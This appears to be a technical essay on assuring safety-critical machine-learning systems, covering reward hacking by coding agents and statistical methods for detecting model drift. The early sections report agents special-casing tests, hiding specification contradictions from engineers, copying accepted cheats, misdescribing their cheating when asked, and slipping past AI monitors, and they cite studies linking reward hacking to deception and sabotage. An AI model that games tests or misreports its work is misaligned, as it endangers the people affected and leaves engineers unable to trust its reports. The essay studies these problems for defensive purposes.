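Nobody appears to have published a rate of reward hacking for safety-related code. *Generating Automotive Code* (2025) presents a framework for producing such code from structured specifications and compares models using general coding benchmarks. *Generation and Verification* (2026) describes an assistant for automotive software and measures its speed and its violations of architecture and coding rules. Language models can also make mistakes without reward hacking, and *Culture Clashes* (2026), which analyses their uses throughout safety engineering, warns that they remain prone to errors and may not meet the quality requirements.

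The 54% rate in *ImpossibleBench* applies only when the tests contradict the specification. If a braking project has 2,000 coding tasks and 1% of them contain such a contradiction, an agent with that rate would cheat on about 11 tasks and hide the contradiction from the engineers each time. Sometimes the test is right and the specification is wrong, and then the engineers lose a chance to correct the safety requirement.

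If Gray Swan's rates held for the same project, the best model would cheat in 16 tasks and the worst in 1,256. These counts are not rates of dangerous failures per hour, because cheats differ in how often they endanger people. A cheat in the code for a status light may never hurt anyone, but the special-cased stopping distance would endanger people whenever a vehicle in the fleet travelled at an untested speed above 1 m/s.

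Cheating on ordinary tasks may also be a sign of worse behaviour elsewhere, as Cawley (2026) argues in the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Some experiments support this. Anthropic's November 2025 study found that reward hacking in production training coincided with deception and sabotage-like actions under some conditions. InternetUA mentions another Anthropic study, from August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misaligned behaviour. Sabotage would be harder to find than special-casing, because an agent that wanted to hide a defect could choose one that the tests were unlikely to reveal.

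### Why more data from a faulty verifier does not help

Moya and colleagues show how a faulty verifier can make training look successful while the agent gets worse. Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, the share of all answers that are correct is:

p(1 − q)

Suppose p rises from 80% to 90% during training while q rises from 10% to 25%. The reward improves, but the share of correct answers falls from 72% to 67.5%. The growth in accepted errors can also reinforce itself, because as these errors become more common, they contribute more to the next update of the model.

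Developers cannot tell from the training records whether the verifier accepted wrong answers, even if they keep every answer, reward and parameter. Moya and colleagues compare a case in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which some are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both cases, so training produces records with the same distribution, and no monitor that uses only these records can distinguish the two.

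The proof assumes that developers have no information about correctness apart from the verifier, but they can get some by auditing a sample of accepted answers. Moya and colleagues use audits to correct the training, which reduces accepted errors and increases correct answers if the correction outweighs the verifier's reward. In their experiment with a language model, correctness fell as the reward rose, and the correction reversed the trend.

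Likewise, running the three original tests on the finished braking function a thousand times would not show what it returns at 1.8 m/s, but one new test at that speed would expose the special-casing.

### Hidden and independently written tests

In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests from agents brought the success rate of cheating close to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks. When Zhong and colleagues let agents read the tests but not change them, performance on the original tasks recovered, though the agents could still write code that special-cased the tests.

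Hidden tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. If none of them checks a speed above 2 m/s, the agent's code can be wrong above that speed and still pass. The tests also become less hidden if the company returns each failure to the agent and lets it try again. In the contradictory tasks with visible tests, allowing several attempts with feedback raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

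Stricter instructions can also reduce cheating, but their effect depends on the model. On the short programming problems with contradictory tests, they reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, while o3 still cheated in 33% of tasks.

Someone other than the coding agent should write the requirements and tests. A second agent may be a poor choice, especially if it uses the same model. Suppose each agent misreads 1% of requirements. If their mistakes are independent, both misread the same requirement in 0.01% of cases. If half of the misreadings come from ambiguous sentences that mislead both agents in the same way, the figure is at least 0.5%, or fifty times as high. For example, both agents might measure a two-metre safety distance from the camera when the engineers meant from the front bumper. The code would then pass the test, but the vehicle would stop too late.

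Agents can also copy each other's cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see teammates' work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated if it had been accepted, and 34% cheated even if an AI reviewer had rejected it. A company that wants independent tests should therefore keep the agents' working records separate and remove rejected cheats from them.

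The third edition of IEC 61508 introduces requirements on levels of independence for safety assurance activities, according to the IEC. Human testers are not automatically independent either, since they can misread an ambiguous requirement in the same way as the developer. Misreading is less likely if the person who wrote the requirement also writes the tests, but the tests will then share any mistake in that person's understanding of the hazard.

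### Formal proof

A formal proof can rule out special-casing because it covers every input in a stated range. For the braking software, engineers could require a proof that the function returns at least 0.5v + v²/2 for every speed v from 0 to 2 m/s. The agent can write the proof, but a separate program should check it against a statement that the agent cannot edit. Otherwise the agent could restrict the statement to speeds below 1 m/s and prove only the weaker claim.

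The proof does not show that the formula fits the vehicle. If wear reduces the braking deceleration from 1 m/s² to 0.8 m/s², the vehicle needs 3.5 m to stop from 2 m/s, but the function may still return 3.0 m. The vehicle would then stop half a metre too late, even though the proof is still valid. A proof about the source code also does not cover compiler errors or a faulty speed sensor unless engineers extend it to include them.

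For the camera model, the difficulty begins earlier, because without a complete specification there is no complete statement to prove.

### Human review

Reviewers can notice problems that no test or formal statement covers, such as a suspicious list of expected answers inside the braking function. *Generation and Verification* describes an assistant that lets developers run its automotive rule checks separately from code generation, so the agent does not decide when to check its work. These checks save reviewers time, but a function that special-cases the expected answers can still comply with every coding rule.

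Asking an agent whether it cheated is unreliable. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that the AI Security Institute found cheating in all five models in its cybersecurity tests. When the institute asked the models about the cheating afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

AI monitors can help reviewers choose what to read. In *ImpossibleBench*, they detected 86% to 89% of cheats on the short problems but only 42% to 65% in the larger projects. If an agent cheated in 16 of the 2,000 braking tasks, monitors that detected 42% to 65% of cheats would miss six to nine of them. Reviewers would have to find the rest without knowing how many there were, in code that was mostly fine.

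Letting an agent ask for human help can reduce cheating. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by flagging it for human intervention, GPT-5's cheating rate in the contradictory projects fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. An engineer must also have the time and authority to respond to each flag by correcting the requirement or the test.

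## Detecting drift when correct answers become known

A company can count a model's errors to find out whether it has got worse in service. In the warehouse, a reviewer could watch the vehicles' recordings after each shift and label every person in a vehicle's path. Software would then compare the labels with the camera model's outputs. Harmful data drift and harmful concept drift both raise the expected loss R, so this method can detect either one without flagging harmless changes.

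Error counts vary by chance even without drift. A drift detector is a statistical procedure that raises an alarm when a change looks too large to be due to chance.

### DDM, EDDM and ADWIN

Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which updates the error rate p after every labelled case. After i cases, the standard deviation of this rate is:

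sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / i)

DDM stores the values of p and s from when their sum was lowest as p_min and s_min. It gives a warning when pᵢ + sᵢ reaches p_min + 2s_min and declares drift at p_min + 3s_min. The developers then train a new model on the cases that have arrived since the warning.

Suppose a model has made 50 errors in 1,000 cases. Its error rate is 5%, s is about 0.7 percentage points, and the limit for drift is about 7.1%. If the true error rate then doubles to 10%, DDM needs roughly 400 more cases to raise the alarm. If the error rate stays at 5% for 10,000 cases before doubling, DDM needs about 960 more, because p is an average over all cases and recent errors change it less when the record is long.

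In tests on artificial data, retraining after DDM's alarms cut a neural network's final error from 35.1% to 0.2% in the best case. A simpler model, the perceptron, gained little or nothing on most of the data sets. On census data from a single date, which should contain no drift, DDM raised no alarm.

The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) counts the cases between consecutive errors. It calculates the mean p′ and standard deviation s′ of these gaps and stores the highest value of p′ + 2s′ so far. According to *From XAI to MLOps* (2024), EDDM gives a warning when the current value falls below 95% of that maximum and declares drift when it falls below 90%.

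When errors are rare and independent, the standard deviation of the gaps is about equal to their mean, so under these limits a rise of only 11% in the error rate is enough to declare drift. *Mining Drifting Data Streams on a Budget* (2021) describes EDDM as starting its comparison after at least 30 errors. The average of 30 gaps typically varies by about 18% through chance alone, so EDDM can declare drift when the error rate hasn't changed. A good model also takes a long time to make 30 errors, about 30,000 cases at an error rate of 0.001.

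ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent results whose length varies. It splits the window at many different points and compares the average error in the older and newer parts. If the averages differ by more than chance would explain, given the number of cases in each part, ADWIN drops the older part. The window therefore grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks after a change, so old successes hide new errors for less time than in DDM.

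In two comparisons, EDDM raised more false alarms than ADWIN. In *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (2023), EDDM had the shortest delay of the detectors tested, but it raised so many alarms that its precision was 0%. DDM and ADWIN had the fewest false alarms on data without drift. *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (2022) used data from an electricity market and found a false positive rate of 0 for ADWIN and 1 for EDDM with every model tested. DDM's rate was 0 with three models and 1 with two others, so an engineer cannot tell from DDM's rule alone how often it will raise a false alarm.

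### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Suppose a company checks every month whether the error rate has risen, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If each check uses new data, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. With weekly checks it is 93%.

Repeated checks on accumulating data reuse earlier data, so the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly than with independent checks, but it still grows. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) used simulations to test a standard confidence bound that should be wrong at most 10% of the time. The bound met that target when checked once. When it was checked repeatedly as data came in, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at some point soon passed 10%.

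DDM has the same weakness because it checks after every case. It also compares the current error rate with the lowest one so far. That low may have been partly luck, in which case the error rate would rise again without any drift.

One correction is to divide the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm among the checks. If the first check gets half of it, the second a quarter and so on, the tenth gets only about 0.005%, and a test that strict will miss real changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that the bounds under this scheme did not tighten as data accumulated. Reducing the shares more slowly gave tighter bounds, but they were still looser than those from a method designed for continuous checking.

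### Sequential monitoring with a guarantee

Podkopaev and Ramdas's own method compares two bounds:

- U is an upper bound on R_test, the model's original expected loss. The testers calculate it once from labelled test cases, and it is wrong with probability at most δ_S.
- Lₜ is a lower bound on the running loss, which is the average expected loss over the first t cases in use. The probability that Lₜ is ever wrong, at any t, is at most δ_T.

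The monitor raises an alarm when:

Lₜ > U + ε_tol

Here ε_tol is the rise in loss the company will tolerate. If the running loss has never exceeded R_test + ε_tol, an alarm can occur only when one of the bounds is wrong. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most δ_S + δ_T, however often anyone checks.

One way to construct Lₜ uses an imaginary bet. To test whether the expected loss is above some value m, a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and multiplies it after each case by 1 + λ(loss − m). The gambler must choose the stake λ before seeing the case and keep it small enough that the money never becomes negative. If the expected loss is m or less, the bet gains nothing on average, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. If the gambler reaches 20, the monitor can report with 95% confidence that the expected loss is above m. This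 version requires the expected loss to stay constant while the monitor runs. When the expected loss keeps changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different bound.

The guarantee holds only if the loss has a known range and the cases are independent. Successive camera frames of the same person are not independent, so the warehouse should count each encounter with a person as one case.

In an experiment with handwritten digits, Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted the images in several ways and set the monitor to detect a rise of 10 percentage points in the error rate. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, although it was arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye. An alarm for any change in the inputs would also have gone off for the harmless distortions.

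Like DDM, a running average reacts slowly after a long period with few errors. Suppose the vehicles have had 100,000 meetings at a miss rate of 0.0002 when the rate rises to 0.002, and the alarm limit is 0.001. The running average reaches the limit only after another 80,000 meetings, in which the vehicles miss about 160 people.

As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every case and raising an alarm as soon as any test does. This no longer limits the chance of ever having a false alarm, but the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ cases, where δ is the error probability of each test. To guarantee an average of at least a million cases, δ must be one in a million.

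### Adding unlabelled data

Unlabelled images take almost no effort to collect, but a reviewer has to spend time labelling them. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses both labelled and unlabelled cases. A second model produces synthetic labels for the unlabelled cases, and a few real labels correct its bias.

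For example, the company could run a larger model on 1,500 recorded meetings that nobody has reviewed. It disagrees with the camera model in 6% of them. In another 100 meetings, the larger model disagrees with the camera model in 5%, but a reviewer finds that the camera model was wrong in only 4%. The larger model has overstated the error rate by one percentage point, so the estimate is:

6% + (4% − 5%) = 5%

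The method can also multiply both synthetic figures by a weight η, which is smaller when the second model is less informative. The estimate is right on average for any η, as long as the monitor sets η using only earlier data. Zhang and colleagues then calculate U and Lₜ from these estimates and use the same alarm rule. They prove that the probability of ever raising a false alarm is again at most δ_S + δ_T, even if the second model is poor. The labelled and unlabelled cases at each step must come from the same distribution, and at least one case must have a real label.

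Their experiments used one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step and mostly allowed a false-alarm probability of 25%, which is high. In an image task with increasing noise, the true loss passed the limit at step 600. Their method raised the alarm at about step 760, and monitoring with the real labels alone did so at about step 800. A method that used no labels raised no alarm in the period tested.

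In a second task, Zhang and colleagues monitored a language model and introduced harder questions from step 200. The loss passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500, compared with step 530 when the monitor used real labels alone. The choice of second model made a larger difference. With η adjusted during monitoring, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest second model and at step 450 with GPT-4.1.

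The 15 extra cases per label help less than one might expect. Synthetic labels widen the range of values the estimate can take, which loosens the bound, so they help only if they reduce random variation enough to compensate. With an inaccurate second model, detection with a fixed η could be slower than with the real labels alone, whereas detection with an adjusted η was about as fast.

The second model must also detect people the camera model misses. If both models miss the same person in a dark aisle, the unlabelled image counts as a success because their outputs match. The real labels correct this error on average, but only when the reviewer happens to receive such a case.

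### The limit for rare failures

Podkopaev and Ramdas tolerated rises of 5 or 10 percentage points in their experiments. The camera model's tested miss rate is only 0.02%, which is far harder to monitor.

Hoeffding's inequality, a common way to calculate U, adds this margin to the measured loss:

√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With n = 10,000 labelled cases and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points. If the model missed two people in those 10,000 meetings, U would be 1.24%, about 62 times the measured rate. The monitor would probably not raise an alarm even if every lamp failed and the vehicles missed 1 person in 100. Reducing the margin to 0.0002 would require about 37 million labelled cases.

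Part of the problem is that Hoeffding's inequality ignores how little the loss varies when errors are rare. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend bounds that take this into account. For two misses in 10,000, an exact calculation gives an upper limit of 0.063%, which is about three times the measured rate but much more useful than the limit from Hoeffding's inequality.

Even with a better bound, drift is hard to detect when misses are rare. If the miss rate rises to 0.001, the third miss comes after 3,000 meetings on average. Three misses are also weak evidence of a rise, since a model with the old rate would have three or more in about 2% of stretches of 3,000 meetings.

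Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, derives a minimum delay that applies to every monitoring method. Let τ be the highest tolerable error rate and r the new one. A sets the strictness about false alarms, whose probability in the first m cases may be at most m/A. When A is large, the worst-case average delay is at least about:

ln A / [r ln(r/τ) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − τ))]

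The expression in brackets is the average evidence per case that the rate is r rather than τ. The table applies the formula to the camera model with τ = 0.0002 and A = 1,000,000, assuming a reviewer labels every meeting.

| New miss rate | Minimum delay in meetings | Misses in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 17,000 | 17 |
| 1 in 480 (the customer's old lamps) | 4,600 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 (every lamp fails) | 470 | 5 |

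Severe faults show up much sooner. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) likewise finds that the expected delay of its detector varies inversely with the rise in loss. Larger fleets also collect the necessary data faster. At ten meetings per vehicle per hour, 100 vehicles collect 17,000 meetings in 17 hours, while a single vehicle needs ten weeks of continuous operation. Proving that a failure rate is as low as SIL 2 demands takes far more data than detecting these increases.

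### Delayed and missing labels

The calculations so far assume that labels arrive immediately. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that in many fields they arrive late or incomplete. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) add that labels are often unavailable during operation. Companies then watch for changes in the inputs and outputs instead.

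In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) simulated how a model that predicts whether people will seek mental health treatment performs as one of the relations it relies on gradually weakens. Their detector raised an alarm when precision fell by more than five percentage points. The first alarm came after about 10 days when labels were available immediately, and after about 17 days when they arrived a week late. When labels arrived a month late, no alarm came during the simulation, which covered only about five weeks. A longer run might well have produced one.

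Podkopaev and Ramdas's method also accepts late labels, but the wait for them adds to the detection delay. If the miss rate of the 100 vehicles rises to 0.001 and labels take 30 days, the fleet misses about 720 people before the first relevant label arrives, compared with 144 at the old rate.

Labelling only some of the cases also slows detection. If a reviewer checks a random 1% of meetings, collecting the 17,000 labelled meetings in the table takes 1.7 million meetings, or ten weeks for the whole fleet. A monitor can save time by requesting more labels when recent ones look bad. For rules of this kind, Cao proves that waiting for the next label adds at least about 100 meetings to the minimum delay at a 1% labelling rate. It is still unknown whether any such rule can reach that minimum.

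Cao also tested a rule that requests labels when the inputs change. On US census data, the best of three rules based on past labels alone took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long as this rule to detect harmful data drift. The input-based rule did badly when the correct answers changed but the inputs stayed the same. In one such task with a labelling rate of 0.2%, it missed all 500 simulated changes within 200,000 cases, while a rule based on past labels missed two. A combination of the two rules missed 49.

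The input-based rule triggered many label requests even when drift was harmless. When Cao moved an income model from California to Washington, DC, the model's error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9%, but the rule triggered requests for more than 99% of the labels.

A company also has to avoid choosing which cases to label in a way that hides errors. If the warehouse reviews a recording only when a vehicle has braked, the reviewer will find every needless stop but no missed people. A random sample avoids this bias, but at a miss rate of 0.0002, a sample of 1,000 meetings has only about a one-in-five chance of containing a miss. In hospitals, even complete records can make a correct prediction look wrong, because treatment may have prevented the predicted outcome.

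### Near misses

Events that are more common than failures can give an earlier signal. Suppose the warehouse records a near miss whenever a vehicle stops less than half a metre from a person, and that this normally happens in 2% of meetings. If drift makes both near misses and actual misses five times as common, near misses rise to 10% of meetings. By Cao's formula, the minimum delay then falls from 17,000 meetings to about 160, which the fleet would collect in ten minutes. A distance sensor can also record a near miss immediately, without a reviewer.

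Near misses can be used to detect drift only if they rise together with actual misses. Dark winter jackets might make the camera model recognise people later, which would increase both. In thick fog, the model might not recognise people at all, and the vehicle would then drive past without making the late stop that counts as a near miss.

Reward hacking can cause a near-miss count based on emergency stops to fall even as the vehicles become more dangerous. The corner-cutting controller made a quarter as many emergency stops as the careful one but had a hundred times as many collisions. To avoid this, the company could count every close pass, whether or not the vehicle stopped, using sensors that do not depend on the camera model.

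## Detecting drift without correct answers

A monitor that receives only a model's inputs and outputs cannot detect every harmful change, however much data it collects. Take the machine whose carriage someone sped up from 1 m/s to 1.5 m/s, and suppose the operators keep standing where they always stood. The distance readings have the same distribution as before, and so do the model's outputs, because the model has not changed. The monitor therefore raises alarms equally often at both speeds:

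P(alarm | concept drift) = P(alarm | no drift) = α

Here α is the false-alarm rate. If the engineers set it to 5% per check, the monitor will still raise an alarm in only 5% of checks at the new speed, even though one answer in twenty is then dangerously wrong. More readings do not help, because they come from the same distribution as before.

The equation holds for pure concept drift, in which P(X) stays the same. If the operators noticed the faster carriage and stepped back, their readings would change and a monitor might detect the change. But the alarm would be a response to the operators' caution, so there would be no alarm if they had not noticed the higher speed.

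### Assumptions that make detection possible

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, say that detecting drift without correct answers is impossible unless one makes assumptions about how inputs (X) and correct answers (Y) change together. They compare the assumption of covariate shift, in which P(Y|X) stays the same, with that of label shift, in which P(X|Y) stays the same.

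A published example is a model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. In January it flags 5% of patients. Suppose its only input is whether the patient has a cough. If covariate shift holds, a patient with a cough is as likely to have pneumonia as in August, and the model's probabilities are still right. If label shift holds, an epidemic has made pneumonia more common, so a patient with a cough is now more likely to have it and the model underestimates the risk. The inputs and outputs look the same in both cases, so choosing between the assumptions requires medical knowledge.

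Label shift allows a simple calculation. Suppose a camera model brakes for 99% of views with a person and 1% of empty views, and 10% of the test views contained a person. It then braked in 10.8% of test views. In use it brakes in 20.6%. If q is the new share of views with a person:

0.99q + 0.01(1 − q) = 0.206, so q = 0.2

People have become twice as common. Lipton and colleagues prove that, under label shift, the distribution of a model's outputs changes if and only if the distribution of classes does. This holds even for an inaccurate model, as long as its outputs distinguish the classes to some extent. If a model braked in half of all views, with or without people, its outputs would contain no information about q.

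The answer is reliable only if the assumption holds. If a smeared lens raised needless stops from 1% to 12% of empty views, the braking rate would also be about 20.6%, and the formula would still give twice as many people as before, even though the number of people had not risen.

### Four ways to compare old and new inputs

Most drift monitors compare a sample of old inputs with a sample of new ones and raise an alarm if the two differ by more than chance would explain. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) tested the main kinds of monitor on small images of digits and everyday objects, altered in ten ways.

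The simplest tests compare one feature at a time. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new data. If 30% of old images and 45% of new ones fall below some brightness, the largest gap is at least 0.15. Testing K features gives K chances of a false alarm, so the Bonferroni correction uses a stricter significance level of α/K for each test. For 32 features and α = 5%, that is about 0.16%.

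Single-feature tests can miss a change in how features combine. Suppose half of all images are dark and half contain a person. People used to walk mostly in bright aisles and now walk mostly in dark ones. Neither share has changed, but the camera model will miss far more people.

A kernel two-sample test compares whole inputs and can detect such a change. It uses a similarity κ that is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for very different ones. The usual statistic, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is:

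MMD² = average κ(old, old) + average κ(new, new) − 2 × average κ(old, new)

If the old and new samples come from the same distribution, an old input resembles new inputs about as much as it resembles other old ones, and the statistic is close to zero. To set a threshold, the monitor pools the inputs, splits them at random many times and recalculates the statistic for each split. It raises an alarm if fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value at least as large as the original split between old and new inputs.

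Engineers can also train a classifier to tell old inputs from new, using half of the data for training and the other half for testing. With 100 test images, random guessing gets 59 or more right less than 5% of the time, so a score of 59 suggests drift. The classifier can rank the images by how typical they are of the new data, which helps an engineer choose which ones to inspect.

The last kind builds on the result about label shift and tests the model's outputs. A model that sorts images into ten classes gives ten probabilities per image, and the monitor applies a single-feature test to each of the ten probabilities.

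| Method | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature tests on pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Kernel test on compressed images | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier for old and new images | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Single-feature tests on model outputs | 47% | 70% | 79% |

The table shows the share of simulated shifts that each method detected. Testing the outputs worked best overall, even for changes that violated the label-shift assumption, and it needs no extra network. It was much weaker when only a tenth of the images had changed, detecting 54% of shifts from 1,000 images.

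The smallest change these tests can detect depends on sample size. For two samples of n inputs each, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raises an alarm at a gap of about 1.36√(2/n). With 100 images per sample, that threshold is 0.19, so the test could miss a rise of 15 percentage points in the share of dark images. With a million images per sample, it is 0.002, and a trivial change in the lighting will trigger an alarm.

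### SafeML

The SafeML monitoring approach measures the statistical distance between a model's training data and the inputs it receives in use, and treats a large distance as a sign that the model's answers are unreliable. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) applies SafeML to a simulated platoon of vehicles that read traffic signs and follow a human driver.

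They used the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the values of one distribution to turn it into the other. If every pixel value rises by 10, for example, the distance is 10. The monitor calculates the distance for each of the three colour channels. It then draws random samples to estimate how often chance alone would give a distance at least as large. By the paper's formula, it flags the input if this probability is 1% or less for any channel. (A sentence below the formula instead requires all three channels to deviate, which would flag far fewer inputs.)

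A Bayesian network, a model of how uncertain events depend on one another, combines the flag with the vehicle's speed, the gap to the vehicle in front and the quality of the sensors. It estimates which of six states the system is in, from "fully safe" to a critical failure of the learned model, in which case the vehicle switches to a simpler form of cruise control.

Combining the evidence this way is more useful than an alarm alone, because a doubtful sign matters less when the gap is wide. The thresholds still need care, because three tests at 1% can falsely flag up to 3% of normal inputs. A vehicle that passes 100 signs a day might then fall back to the simpler mode three times a day unnecessarily. The distance also does not increase when a sign looks the same but no longer applies, for example because the road authority has changed the rules for that class of vehicle.

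### Why a drift alarm does not show that errors have risen

None of these tests measures the average loss r(x), which determines whether a change in the inputs is harmful.

Rabanser and colleagues accidentally found drift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits that researchers had assumed was split at random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. The difference was highly statistically significant but did not reduce the model's accuracy. In another experiment, they trained a model on photographs of objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs taken from the other. The drift test detected the change, but the model performed as well as before.

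Drift alarms on hospital data can also occur without a matching drop in accuracy. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a Canadian hospital group. A kernel test on the images and the model's outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19, with some delay, but the model's AUC, averaged over 14 findings, hardly changed. The average may hide changes in individual findings, since their scores varied more than the overall figures when the researchers changed the mix of hospital sites.

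The monitor's sensitivity also had little to do with how dangerous the drift was. When Kore and colleagues replaced part of the sample with patients aged 18 to 35, the monitor detected a 5% replacement, but with patients over 65 it needed 30%. With samples of 4,000 images, it detected a 40% replacement with male patients, but with 500 images it missed even a 50% replacement. A hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a day would need 40 days to collect 4,000.

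In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) constructed changes to a model's internal features that cannot affect its outputs. The chest X-ray classifiers they studied turn each image into 1,024 features h, and a final layer converts these into outputs Wh + b. Adding to h any change δ for which Wδ = 0 leaves every output the same. For example, if the output is the sum of two features, raising one by 3 and lowering the other by 3 has no effect. In the chest X-ray classifiers, 1,013 of the 1,024 independent directions had no effect on any output.

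A monitor of the internal features raised an alarm for all six of these inert changes, while a monitor of the outputs raised none. Across 30 realistic alterations such as blur, noise and rotation, the feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. The two classifiers were mediocre, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, but repeating the test of inert changes on two better classifiers gave the same result.

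Output monitoring worked well for errors in the predicted probabilities. The shift in the average output probability predicted this damage with less than half the error of a guess based on past averages. For the loss of AUC, the same signal did worse than that guess, and a feature-based signal did best. An engineer therefore has to decide which kind of failure matters before choosing a monitor.

Neither kind helps much with rare failures. Suppose 10% of camera views contain a person and the miss rate rises from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 480, as it did in the warehouse with old lamps. The share of views in which the vehicle brakes would fall by only about 0.02 percentage points. A test of the outputs would need roughly 40 million independent views from before the change, and as many from after, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that fall. Well before that many views were collected, ordinary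 variation in how many people walk the aisles would hide it.

A company can still use an alarm about inputs to decide when to pay for labels. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the images that the old-versus-new classifier scores as most typical of the new data. In their experiments, they needed to label between a thousandth and a hundredth of the whole sample to estimate accuracy well. That was enough to reveal large drops in accuracy, but it would not reveal a rise in rare failures.

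Kore and colleagues point out that drift can also invalidate a company's existing checks. Suppose a hospital whose patients are 90% male reviews the model's results for 90 men and 10 women each month. If the model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, the measured error rate is about 9%. If the patients become 90% female and nobody changes the sample, the measured rate stays at about 9% while the true rate rises to about 19%. With a drift alarm, the reviewers would know to draw a new sample.

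### Using disagreement to look for harmful drift

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that aims to ignore harmless drift. It relies on the idea that several models can fit the same training data equally well and still give different answers on other inputs. The training data probably determined the answer wherever these models agree, but the deployed model's answers may be unreliable where they disagree.

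D3M has three steps:

1. **Train.** The developers train a neural network whose last layer gives a probability distribution over the scores for each class instead of fixed scores. The deployed model uses the average prediction. Sampling from the distribution gives slightly different versions of the model.
2. **Calibrate.** The developers draw a batch of normal inputs that they did not use for training, and count how often each sampled version disagrees with the deployed model. They record the highest disagreement rate in the batch and repeat this for many batches.
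3. **Monitor.** In use, the monitor calculates the highest disagreement rate for each new batch. It raises an alarm if this reaches the 1 − α quantile of the recorded rates.

Suppose the warehouse uses batches of 50 images and α is 10%. In 90% of normal batches, even the version that disagrees most with the camera model does so on fewer than seven images, so the monitor raises an alarm at seven or more. The monitor needs neither labels nor the original training data, which helps a hospital that is not allowed to keep patient records on every device.

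The table gives detection rates for two medical tasks in which the model was known to do worse on the new data. One is predicting heart disease at different hospitals. The other, Camelyon17, is finding cancer in microscope images of lymph nodes from hospitals that stain and scan their slides differently.

| Method | Heart disease, 10 patients | Heart disease, 50 patients | Camelyon17, 10 images | Camelyon17, 50 images |
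|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38% | 69% | 89% | 99% |
| Detectron | 24% | 82% | 97% | 96% |
| Classifier for old and new data | 15% | 98% | 11% | 59% |
| Kernel test | 9% | 27% | 42% | 69% |
| Test on model outputs | 13% | 46% | 16% | 87% |

Detectron also uses disagreement, but it trains new models during monitoring and needs the original training data to do so. D3M performed almost as well on the microscope images. On heart disease, however, D3M's detection rate with 50 patients had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten training runs, so a company that trained the monitor once could get a good one or a nearly useless one.

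Nguyen and colleagues also used hospital records to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. They trained a model on records from before 2018 and applied it to later half-years. Its performance barely fell, and D3M raised fewer false alarms than the methods they compared it with. They then trained another model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the new data. Its performance fell clearly, and D3M detected the change about as well as the best alternatives.

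### What D3M assumes

The theory behind D3M assumes that the correct answer to each input stays the same, so it excludes concept drift. At the sped-up machine, every sampled version would classify an operator 1.5 m away as far enough from the carriage, because that was true in all the training data.

Without concept drift, if the model's error rate rises, the true rule, which fits the old data well, must disagree with the model more often than before. The converse is more doubtful, because a model can be right about inputs on which other versions disagree with it. To prove the converse, Nguyen and colleagues require the disagreement rate to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the model's original error rate and κ is an upper limit on how much the probability of any set of inputs can change. But the inputs on which two fixed models disagree are one such set, so their share can rise by at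 most κ. No real shift can meet the requirement, so the link from disagreement to errors rests on the experiments.

This also weakens the guarantee about false alarms. D3M limits their rate to about α only when disagreement has not risen, so drift that makes the sampled versions disagree can still trigger alarms even if the deployed model makes no more errors than before.

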